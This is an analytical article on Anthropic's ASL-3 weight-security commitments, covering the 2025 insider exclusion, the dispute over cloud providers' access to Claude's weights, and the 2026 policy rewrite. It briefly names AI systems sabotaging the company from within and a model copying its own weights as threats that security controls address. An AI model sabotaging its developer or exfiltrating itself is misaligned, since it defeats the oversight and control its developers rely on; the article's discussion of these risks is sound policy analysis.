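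At AI R&D-4, the threshold where a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company argued that its threat models generally do not depend on theft. It was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within. This argument had no direct bearing on the launch, since the activation concerned CBRN-3, and it fits poorly with the rest of the policy. Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own, but the only ASL standard it required at AI R&D-4 was the Security Standard, whose purpose is to stop the theft of weights. It is hard to see why that standard applies if theft hardly matters at that threshold, and if theft matters enough to guard against criminals, Anthropic needed a further reason for not also guarding against the employees best placed to commit it.

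### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt thought the new rule was defensible for CBRN-3 and had some sympathy with the view that security is less important there. But he pointed out that someone might steal a model simply because it was valuable, and that the copy could then spread widely. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a given model, so a leaked copy could become more dangerous over time. This is a good reply to Anthropic's point about numbers, because it holds even if no employee wants to help a novice build a weapon.

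He also objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many people the exclusion covered. Anthropic had not explained "systems that process model weights" or said what share of staff could get access to them. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covers everyone whose access to the weights isn't limited to a tightly restricted and trusted interface, which might be a high fraction of employees. The changelog's "relatively small number" does not contradict him, because it refers to employees who might be capable of theft, a group for which Anthropic also published no figure. A researcher may be able to request access without being able to get the weights past the limits on outgoing data.

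The number of excluded employees matters because each one adds to the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. With 20 employees, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2% a year, and with 500 it is about 5%. Anthropic could defend 0.2% as negligible much more easily than 5%. Outsiders could judge which figure is closer from a rough headcount, which would probably not help an attacker much.

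Greenblatt's most important argument was that the exclusion also weakens Anthropic's promises about outside attackers who are still in scope. Criminal groups commonly break into a company by hacking an employee and using that employee's access. If Anthropic's defences could not stop the employee, he doubted that they could stop a gang in control of the employee's account, and in that case he was sceptical that the company was "highly protected" against organised cybercrime.

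How far this holds depends on what the attacker has taken over. A gang with only a stolen password lacks the physical security key that Anthropic requires for access to the weights, so a company could stop the gang without being able to stop the researcher. A gang that controls the researcher's laptop can wait until the researcher logs in with the key and then act as the researcher, which makes the two much harder to tell apart. In either case, two-party control still requires someone else's approval, but it works against a dishonest researcher for much the same reason that it works against a hacked one. If it is strong enough to justify the promise about criminals, Anthropic should have been able to promise a good deal about researchers too, and it does not explain in the changelog why it did not.

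Greenblatt also saw a loss for Anthropic's own staff. An employee who knows something about security can judge a company's defences by asking how easily he or she could steal the weights. Under version 2.1, an engineer who concluded that it would be easy had reason to think the company was missing its standard, and could report this anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer as possible noncompliance. Under version 2.2, the same weakness would not violate any published requirement, though the engineer could still report it, because Anthropic committed to giving staff ways to raise other concerns, including about the overall risk of its models. Employees without access can still apply the test to themselves, but most probably know less about where the weights are and how someone might remove them.

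His last objection was that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model from the threshold that triggers it up to the threshold for ASL-4, so reasons that apply only at the bottom of this range are not sufficient. The range extends up to CBRN-4, where a model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme, and AI R&D-5, where it would compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic measured that progress in effective training compute, which combines larger training runs with better methods, and estimated that it grew by an average of about 35 times a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years' growth in one would therefore be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times.

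A model just short of that would be very valuable to a rival developer or a foreign state. Greenblatt estimated that a model just over AI R&D-4 would speed up AI research to perhaps 1.5 times its normal pace, and he feared that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until the pace reached around 5 times normal. He suggested that AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security instead, though he thought even ASL-4 would not withstand a serious effort by a state.

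Anthropic's reasons do not answer this well. The changelog covers the dangers at CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4, where the range begins, but sabotage by an AI system is not the only risk once stolen weights could speed up someone else's research. Anthropic said it was committed to improving its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels, but it set no date or intermediate requirement. Its models also moved closer to the upper part of the range while version 2.2 was in force. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but reported that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder.

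Greenblatt wrote that other developers had worse security commitments, and that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the CBRN-3 threshold and had much weaker safeguards. He gave Anthropic credit for its page of policy updates and marked-up comparison of versions, which made the change easy to find. He did not think that temporarily weaker security for Opus 4 was a very big deal in itself, but he worried about what would happen if companies handled much more dangerous models the same way.

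### Whether Anthropic had met the old requirement

Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Anthropic had broken its own policy, which would matter even if the new rule were a good one. The policy required ASL-3 security once Anthropic found that it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May and presumably made that finding some time earlier. If it did so before 14 May, version 2.1 applied until that date. Anthropic would have had little reason to loosen version 2.1 a week before the launch if its controls already met it. Greenblatt therefore suspected that Anthropic's controls met the new requirement but not the old one, and that the company might have been out of compliance until it changed the text.

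He granted that Anthropic could have complied throughout, and gave three ways in which this might have happened:

- **Temporary measures:** Anthropic might have met the old requirement with measures too costly to keep up, and could have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until it had changed the policy.
- **A late security review:** a last-minute check that the standard did not require might have shown that security was inadequate, and Anthropic might then have used temporary measures until the change. Greenblatt thought it would be bad to depend on such a check.
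- **A late finding about the model:** Anthropic might have decided only after 14 May that it could not rule out the threshold. This would have left at most eight days before release, and Greenblatt hoped it was not the explanation. Delaying the tests until the requirement had dropped would have been especially bad.

Anthropic may well have used temporary measures, because it expressly allowed them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about them, but not the public. It is harder to judge when Anthropic reached its formal finding on Opus 4, because the activation report gives no date. Anthropic's early decision to put stronger protections on its next model did not by itself start the duty. Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and reach a formal finding within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable.

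Another innocent explanation, which Greenblatt did not list, is that Anthropic's staff may have wanted a requirement they could clearly show they met. "Most insider risk" is vague, and they had to argue in writing that their measures satisfied it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to settle ambiguities, and could have declared the old footnote satisfied. Anthropic published an amendment instead, which counts somewhat in its favour, but it may also have done so because nobody there believed the old wording could be read that broadly.

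Greenblatt publicly asked what had triggered the change and why Anthropic believed it had remained in compliance. The company appears not to have answered him publicly. A spokesperson defended Anthropic's process for changing the policy in comments to Obsolete on launch day, but was responding to questions about the dropped ASL-4 promise.

Anthropic has also not reported a breach. In October 2024 it disclosed a few small departures from its first policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. Its updates page, as revised in May 2026, has no similar entry about security in May 2025. This is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since the earlier disclosures were all about model tests and the company decides what to list.

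So far, no public evidence settles whether Anthropic met the old requirement. The suspicion is reasonable, because the changelog gives reasons for the new rule but doesn't explain why it came that week. But it is still an inference from timing. A reviewer with access to Anthropic's records could probably settle the question with a few dates: when the company found that it could not rule out the threshold, when its controls were working, and when the board approved the amendment.

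### Changing a rule just before it applies

One reader who replied to Greenblatt defended late changes in principle, arguing that a company that does not understand the risks years in advance will learn more as a model approaches the threshold, and may reasonably conclude that a lower requirement is enough. Because the policies are voluntary, the reader expected this to happen sometimes even when a company judges fairly. The reader accepted that outsiders cannot easily tell a fair judgment from a biased one, and saw this as a major reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies.

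Greenblatt answered that much of the value of publishing a policy in advance is that people can comment and press for a better one. If a company changes the policy at the last minute, people may not have time to understand the change before it takes effect. He thought a reasonable company might sometimes do this, but he wanted people to regard it as somewhat bad by default, particularly without a satisfactory explanation. Obsolete, writing about the ASL-4 promise, similarly accepted that new information can justify an update but said companies should distinguish clearly between clarifying a detail and giving up a commitment.

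This seems right for the insider exclusion. Anthropic cited no discovery about Opus 4 that made theft by employees less worrying, and it could have given both of its reasons months earlier. The reader who had defended late changes was fairly sympathetic to Greenblatt's reply and suggested that companies allow a public comment period, even a short one, before a change takes effect. Anthropic had committed only to publishing changes before they took effect and recording them in a changelog, with no minimum notice.

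## The dispute of late 2025 over cloud providers

Anthropic rents computers from other companies to run Claude, so copies of the model's weights are stored in buildings it does not control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and all three also develop their own AI models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post there titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that these companies could take the weights if their executives wanted to, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand such theft. Two Anthropic employees replied, and much of the argument was about whether a cloud company's staff are "insiders".

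Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, had raised the same complaint in a public comment more than two months earlier, and Habryka had sent roughly the same text to Anthropic one or two months before he published it. Habryka went public on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, after the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expressed concern about the partnership. He also thought that Anthropic had weakened its defences against outside attackers over the previous few months.

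### The argument

Habryka began by observing that a developer's weights are no safer than the companies that host them. His conclusion depends on four premises, some better supported than others.

| Premise | What it rests on | Documented or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including its cloud providers' own | The list of attackers in scope | The list is documented; applying it to cloud providers is Habryka's reading |
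| Claude's weights are in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres | The many cloud regions where customers can use Claude | Well supported for Amazon and Google, doubtful for Microsoft at the time; "ordinary" is his inference |
| An executive there could order physical access to the machines | His view of how little Anthropic can monitor | Estimate |
| A competent team with that access could extract the weights | The general difficulty of protecting hardware from its owner, and Anthropic's own research | Estimate, with some support from Anthropic |

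Habryka thought it very unlikely that the cloud companies could be counted among the ten or so elite groups that the standard excludes. The theft he had in mind requires neither state backing nor undiscovered software flaws. If Amazon and Google were on the list, many other organisations with comparable skills would be too, and the total would be well past ten. Neither Anthropic employee relied on this exclusion in reply.

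The evidence that the weights were on the cloud provider's own infrastructure is stronger for Amazon and Google than for Microsoft. Sondre (2026), a customer on Microsoft's support forum, wrote in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* that Claude ran on Amazon's and Google's own infrastructure when used through those clouds, but still ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic when used through Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* supports the point about Foundry, because it describes the "hosted on Anthropic" option as the former Foundry preview. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that by June 2026 customers could also choose a version in which the model runs on Microsoft's machines.

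Claude's release in Foundry in November 2025 therefore did not show that its weights were in Microsoft's data centres, though they have since arrived there. (The label doesn't show who owned the building either, since Anthropic's own service can run on rented machines.) This mainly weakens Habryka's postscript, where he guessed that the Microsoft partnership had made the breach much worse. He believed Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Google's or Amazon's, and suspected that many attackers without a state's resources could now reach the weights. He had little evidence for this beyond Microsoft's reputation, and wrote that he was "really not confident" of it.

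Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have cameras on all the machines that hold its weights, or tamper-proof records of visits. Even if it had both, it could hardly verify what they showed, because the cloud provider controls the building and much of the equipment. This is plausible, but he had not seen Anthropic's contracts with the cloud companies.

Habryka's claim about extraction drew the most technical objection. One reader replied that competent cloud companies design their systems to keep even their own staff out of customers' data. The reader cited Amazon's Nitro System, which has no administrator account that can override the restrictions, and in which the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Habryka agreed that nobody can just walk up to a server and take the weights, but he thought a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access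 to the hardware could get them. The NCC Group review is the best evidence cited against him, and it makes theft by a lone technician look much harder. The findings quoted in the exchange don't settle whether Amazon could defeat its own hardware protections if its management wanted to.

Habryka cared about whether the RSP meant anything. He had long considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite, quotes him calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". He did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he was not even sure that good security there is good for the world. One reply suggested that weak security might slow the AI race, since a company will hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that rivals can steal. However, a thief might instead want the model's help with a biological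 weapon.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first. He wrote that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and agreed that it would have been in violation if it had. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

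This apparent denial could mean either that Anthropic is confident no cloud company could take the weights, or that it applies the same standard everywhere but believes the standard does not cover such a theft. Habryka asked Clinton whether he meant that the providers could not extract the weights even with high-level executive support, and granted that Anthropic would then be in compliance. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record. The part of the reply that Habryka could report suggests the second meaning.

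Holden Karnofsky, who works on the RSP at Anthropic, then wrote that the scenario was out of scope under the May change. He treated this as separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also found the scenario puzzling, because he did not think the cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. He also did not expect executives to approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable.

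Habryka objected that a cloud company's employees are not Anthropic's insiders. Karnofsky replied that people with authorised access form a natural category. He argued that they are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and that extra protection against them is worth relatively little because a company already has its own reasons to keep the group small and well vetted. This argument works better for Anthropic's staff than for a partner's, because Anthropic can choose and dismiss its own staff but can influence who works in an Amazon data centre only through its agreement with Amazon.

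He also did not think that theft by a cloud provider would add appreciably to the danger at this level of capability, though it could with more capable models. He was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought that security which stops most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

For a model at CBRN-3, Karnofsky's argument about harm is strong, because Amazon has no use for a biological weapon and would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret. But it supports writing an exclusion, and the dispute was about whether Anthropic had written one. Most corporate spies also want a commercial advantage rather than a weapon, whoever employs them, so the same reasoning would remove corporate espionage teams from the standard altogether, even though Anthropic had listed them as in scope.

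### Two readings of "insider"

The policy's text favours Habryka. The insider footnote applies only to "internal employees", and corporate espionage teams appear separately in the same list, with no footnote. Habryka also posted an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot, which cited passages in Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard that deal with vendors under "supply chain" and insider risk under "workforce". Those passages are relevant, though the chatbot's opinion is weak evidence.

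Habryka also argued that counting a partner's executives as insiders with access would have absurd consequences. On that reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of rival companies in return for a promise not to use them. If one of them broke the promise, Anthropic would still have kept to its policy, because that executive would be out of scope.

The text also offers some support for Karnofsky's reading. The footnote defines the excluded group by access and does not mention employers. The rule that models on a partner's servers must meet the same criteria as those on Anthropic's own also suggests an equal standard rather than a stricter one. If Anthropic does not promise to stop its own engineers who have access, it would be odd for it to promise to stop equivalent engineers at Google. Nobody made this argument in the exchange, but it is probably the best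 textual case for his side. It applies much better to a Google engineer who needs access to keep Claude running than to a team that an executive sends in to steal the model.

Karnofsky supported his reading with a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which he found by searching for "insider risk". CISA defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and its examples include contractors and vendors. This is broader than the reading Habryka defended, "employees or at most contractors of Anthropic". However, the definition depends on authorisation, and an Amazon executive has authority over Amazon's building and machines but not necessarily over the weights that Anthropic keeps on them. The definition therefore supports Karnofsky's reading for partners in general, but supports it much less in the case Habryka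 described.

RAND's report on weight security, which Anthropic had said it would follow where appropriate, does not settle the dispute. One commenter found a passage that gives company employees as an example of insider threats, so the term could include other people, but noted that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

Habryka said he had talked to 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and had met nobody outside Anthropic who found Karnofsky's definition natural. These were people he happened to ask, so this is weak evidence about how security professionals in general would read the policy. Habryka estimated a roughly 75% chance that a mutually agreed third party would side with him. Karnofsky acknowledged that his own reading might be the idiosyncratic one, but remained unconvinced.

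### How many people the exclusion covered

The choice of reading affects how many people Anthropic's promise leaves out. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky gave no figure, but he thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in the group, and he did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

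Habryka and Karnofsky were partly counting different groups. Habryka meant everyone who could reach the machines, because the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky meant people with permission to access the weights themselves. A technician who replaces faulty parts in a data centre is in the first group but probably not the second. If Habryka's total and Karnofsky's answer were both right for a single group, that group would include more than 1,000 of Anthropic's own employees. That is far more than the 50 to 100 that Habryka's readers expected, though it would fit Greenblatt's earlier guess that the exclusion might cover a high fraction of the staff.

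### Whether a cloud company would try

Habryka also made two personal guesses. He thought it about 50% likely that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. He compared the scale of the scandal that would result to that of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which he took as evidence that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud.

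The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued on Twitter that Microsoft had far more to lose than to gain from stealing Claude. Habryka agreed that the theft did not look like a good bet yet, but described conditions under which it might become one. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's value depended on having the best AI model, that stealing Claude raised its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of getting caught was 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10). The theft would pay if the scandal cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value, since a 10% chance of losing 30% is an expected loss of 3%.

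Hodak rejected this view. He expected that such an attack would send executives to prison and probably lead to criminal prosecution of the company, and he put the chance that Microsoft has a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. His objection is persuasive about the present, and an attempt is unlikely even by Habryka's 6% estimate. But Anthropic promised to withstand the groups it named, regardless of how likely each was to attack, and a rival AI developer has more use for Claude's weights than most companies do.

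### What Anthropic asks of its partners

In its activation report, Anthropic required partners to implement "equivalent security controls" for the models they host. It listed nine kinds:

- multi-factor authentication and role-based access
- review of code by more than one person
- checks that nobody has altered the software, and separation from other customers' systems
- insider threat protections
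- audit logs, penetration testing and an approval step for access to deployed models

These controls should make theft by a single dishonest employee much harder. Anthropic has not published the agreements behind them or any results from checking them. The partner also operates most of them. A data-centre manager can review logs and refuse a subordinate access, but both work for the executive in Habryka's scenario. Anthropic listed attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among those it had prepared for, which treats the provider as a victim rather than the thief.

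The item on insider threats supports part of each side's argument. If Anthropic wants partners to guard against their own staff, it evidently regards them as a danger to the weights, as Habryka did. Anthropic also uses the word "insider" for people it does not employ, which is how Karnofsky said the word was meant.

Anthropic was meanwhile working on a way to depend less on its partners' honesty. On 18 June 2025, less than four weeks after the activation, it published *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper written with Pattern Labs, an AI security company. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explains that Anthropic would store the weights in encrypted form, and that only a small program called a loader could decrypt them, when the model needs them. The loader runs in its own virtual machine, separate from the rest of the system, and accepts only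 code that several engineers have reviewed.

The loader cannot decrypt anything without keys from a separate server, which releases them only if the approved software is running with the right settings. A security chip records each stage of the machine's start-up and produces a fingerprint of the result, and the server compares this fingerprint with the expected one. Someone who changed the software to copy the weights would also change the fingerprint, so the server would not release the keys.

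The proof covers the software, but a company that owns the machine can also tamper with the hardware. Encrypted memory protects against some physical attacks and against a malicious hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with the specialised chips that run the model were not yet well established. It said that until it closed that gap, it would "rely on our compute providers" for security in the physical data centre and in the hypervisor. It called the work early and did not predict its outcome.

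That sentence supports Habryka more directly than anything he quoted, because in it Anthropic does not claim that the technology alone would stop a hostile provider. The sentence doesn't prove his case, since Anthropic may have contracts, inspections or technical measures that protect it against a provider but that it does not discuss. A year later *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, still described Anthropic's publication as a high-level design. It also warned that a cloud host could violate the privacy of data on the machines it runs. The paper is about users' data, but decrypted weights on the same machines probably face a similar risk.

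The number of companies Anthropic relies on has also grown. *Anthropic's compute week*, by sensemaker, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and that Bloomberg reported a $1.8 billion deal with Akamai. Every new site that runs Claude adds another owner whose staff can reach the machines, and SpaceX, like Google, develops models that compete with Claude.

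### Concessions on both sides

Karnofsky made his most important concession late in the exchange, when Habryka pointed to the words "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he did not know, "even after asking around", why Anthropic had worded the footnote as it did. He then wrote that he regarded partners' employees who have physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, as in scope.

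This changed Anthropic's defence. Karnofsky had first said that the standard did not cover the scenario at all, so it did not matter whether a cloud company could take the weights. On his later account, Anthropic had promised to withstand many of the people Habryka was worried about, so it mattered a great deal whether they could succeed. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them and broadly in line with the letter and spirit of the standard. He added that this was not his call and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

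Habryka thought it an extreme stretch to count a cloud company's employees as insiders, but accepted that this reading was "not wholly inconsistent" with the wording. He also accepted that Anthropic would comply if its providers could not extract the weights, and that it could not publish everything about its defences. He did not accept that Anthropic was in fact protected. Even on Karnofsky's narrower definition, he thought the exclusion might leave out hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. The exclusion would matter most if those people included the cloud companies' top executives. Karnofsky did not say whether those executives had authorised access, but he rejected the idea that Anthropic would dismiss a theft merely because the thief was out of scope.

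Anthropic never conceded a breach, and nobody outside the company has shown one. Habryka had the stronger argument about what the policy meant, and Karnofsky's later account moved considerably closer to Habryka's view. It is still unclear whether a cloud company could have taken the weights. Neither of the two officers who settle ambiguities in the policy ruled on this one in the exchange.

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the text. He most preferred an explicit exclusion for major cloud providers, then a different word for the people Anthropic meant to leave out, then a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version, but had also come to doubt that a policy should be this detailed. Anthropic replaced the whole policy three months later.

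## What ASL-3 means under Anthropic's rewritten policy of 2026

When Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, it stopped publishing a standard that its ASL-3 security had to meet. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), ASL-3 is a name for protections the company already had, which it promises to keep at least as strong as they were. Anthropic no longer has to take interim measures or delete a model's weights if the security falls short.

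### Where the security commitments went

Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for future protections, and a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which assesses the company's models and describes their current protections.

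Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The details may change, but the measures are to remain at least as robust.

In 2025 Anthropic promised that its protections would stop most of the listed attackers. It now promises not to weaken those protections. This is stricter in one respect, because the old policy let Anthropic drop a control as long as the rest still stopped most of those attackers, while the new wording seems to rule out any change that makes the protections weaker overall. But outsiders don't know how strong the protections were at the start, so they have little basis for judging whether a change has weakened them.

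In a footnote, Anthropic weakens the promise further by explaining that the column of plans summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and related documents, and adds no new ones. The closest commitment elsewhere is that Anthropic will keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe, "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic can therefore depart from a described control and still keep to its policy, provided it reports the change.

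The recommendation for the same models is weaker than the old standard. Under it, developers should have a strong argument that theft of the weights would not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to RAND's SL2. The 2025 standard also required protection against organised criminals and corporate spies.

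Anthropic recommends much stronger security, roughly RAND's SL4, for two more dangerous kinds of model. One could help expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons. The other could automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams. For the second kind, Anthropic also recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that controls bind everyone up to the chief executive. These recommendations cover the people Anthropic had excluded from ASL-3 in May 2025.

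But Anthropic does not plan to meet these industry recommendations unilaterally. For models that could help develop new weapons, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It could therefore recommend SL4 to the industry while keeping such a model under ASL-3 security, and still comply with its own policy. For models that automate research, it plans security research and better monitoring but does not commit to a security level.

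Anthropic also no longer intends to define an ASL-4 standard in advance. In "Appendix B: Notes on ASLs", it keeps the levels only to describe protections on existing models. It found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should address.

The security goals are in the Roadmap. One was to launch "moonshot" projects, ambitious research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic counted this goal as complete on 2 April 2026, when it had selected two projects and begun work on them. Completing the goal shows that the research has started, but doesn't show that the weights are safer. Anthropic then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the two projects. Another goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them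 for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders.

Anthropic calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal with a clear test, which was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had met this goal, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of bounties. Outsiders have less information for judging progress on the security goals because Anthropic redacts the public Roadmap, partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the full version.

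### The security described in the Risk Reports

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) now lists the attackers that ASL-3 should withstand. Anthropic applies the new policy to every model in that report, regardless of release date, so the detailed standard of 2025 no longer applies even to Claude Opus 4, which launched under it.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic still says it will "aim to be" highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights, with nearly the same exclusions as before. Anthropic dropped the rest of the standard because it had found the specific lists of required controls "overly rigid". That criticism fits the 2023 policy better than the one replaced in 2026, because Anthropic had already replaced most of the specific practices with broad criteria in October 2024.

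The report's appendix on weight security has a slightly different scope. It describes a programme to protect the weights against "most non-state attackers", including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques were in scope in 2025. They are now neither on this list nor clearly covered by the exclusions, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic still promises to stop them.

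Anthropic also gives a new reason for leaving sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of ASL-3. It writes that defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In May 2025 it had argued that the dangers at this level did not warrant protection against such insiders. Both reasons can be true, but the gap doesn't matter much if the protection is unnecessary, whereas if Anthropic has not managed to build it, the gap will matter more with each more capable model. The newer explanation also fits Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the earlier insider requirement, though it describes Anthropic's security nine months later and doesn't prove that the company was ever in breach.

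Anthropic lists ten notable controls, several of them familiar from May 2025, such as two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and approved-software lists on employees' devices. Others are more specific:

- Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights.
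- Technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the secure area.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the attacker has valid credentials.

The last of these addresses part of Greenblatt's worry about hacked employees, because a gang could not use a researcher's stolen credentials from its own computers.

Anthropic also reveals here that its weights take up several terabytes. It still doesn't publish its limit on outgoing data, so outsiders can't work out how long a thief would need to copy the weights.

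The new details make the account more informative, but they do not show how well the controls work. Anthropic writes that its programme "attempts to implement" several layers of defence and that it has "attempted to broadly align" with general security standards. The appendix has no test results, no figure for security staff and no update on the exceptions and bypasses that the company had planned to reduce. Anthropic removed some of the text on two-person approval, and all of a neighbouring appendix, for public safety reasons. Both redactions may be justified, but they leave readers unable to judge two-person approval, the control that most directly protects the weights.

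By February 2026 Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some older models, but not for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2. In a passage of less than a page in the section on misaligned models, Anthropic lists weight security, sandboxes and reviews of code changes among the measures that can block harmful actions by its own AI. Weight security now has a wider purpose, because a control that stops a thief from copying the weights may also stop a model from copying itself.

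### Insiders and cloud partners

Karnofsky had said in late 2025 that he would push for clearer wording on insiders. The rewrite did not settle his dispute with Habryka. Anthropic's policy no longer defines an ASL-3 insider, and the definition in the February Risk Report is essentially the old one, including the phrase "systems that process model weights", which had puzzled Karnofsky.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", as though these were two groups. Its own definition of sophisticated insiders already includes anyone in the second group, so the extra words may be a slip.

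One change favours Karnofsky's reading. In version 2.2, the definition was part of a footnote to "internal employees", which was Habryka's best evidence that it did not cover a cloud company's staff. In the Risk Report, the definition stands alone and does not mention who employs the insider. But corporate spies remain in scope, and Anthropic did not add an exclusion for cloud providers, the fix Habryka most wanted.

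The new policy also has no equivalent of the old rule on models hosted by other companies. The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but the policy no longer sets a security standard to check them against. Anthropic may well still require the same controls of its partners.

For the most capable models, Anthropic proposes instead that companies subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google were part of such a regime, Anthropic could meet its own recommendation without proving that Google could not steal Claude's weights. This makes sense if the regime can punish theft or remove the motive for it, but no such regime existed when Anthropic wrote the recommendation.

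### Changes from version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the current version. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has kept the same wording on ASL-3 protections, theft of weights and SL4, but has changed the thresholds at which the SL4 recommendation applies.

Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of the policy, effective 26 May. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could give significant help towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19.

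Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research twice. A model reaches it if AI could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons probably connected with automation. Since version 3.4, the second condition has required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI restores it to its usual pace, AI has doubled the rate but the threshold is not met. Anthropic set the test this way to detect runaway acceleration. This seems the wrong test for weight security, because a model that can do so much research would be just as valuable to a thief whether or not the field was speeding up.

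Version 3.4 also narrowed Anthropic's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with its staff. The promise had covered all staff with regular clearance. It now covers at least 200 employees, and the others receive a minimally redacted version. This limits how many people can leak sensitive details, but also how many can notice errors in the company's description of its security. In return, Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version.

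### Old and new commitments under the five questions

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the tier? | Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has reached CBRN-3 or AI R&D-4 | The model could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons |
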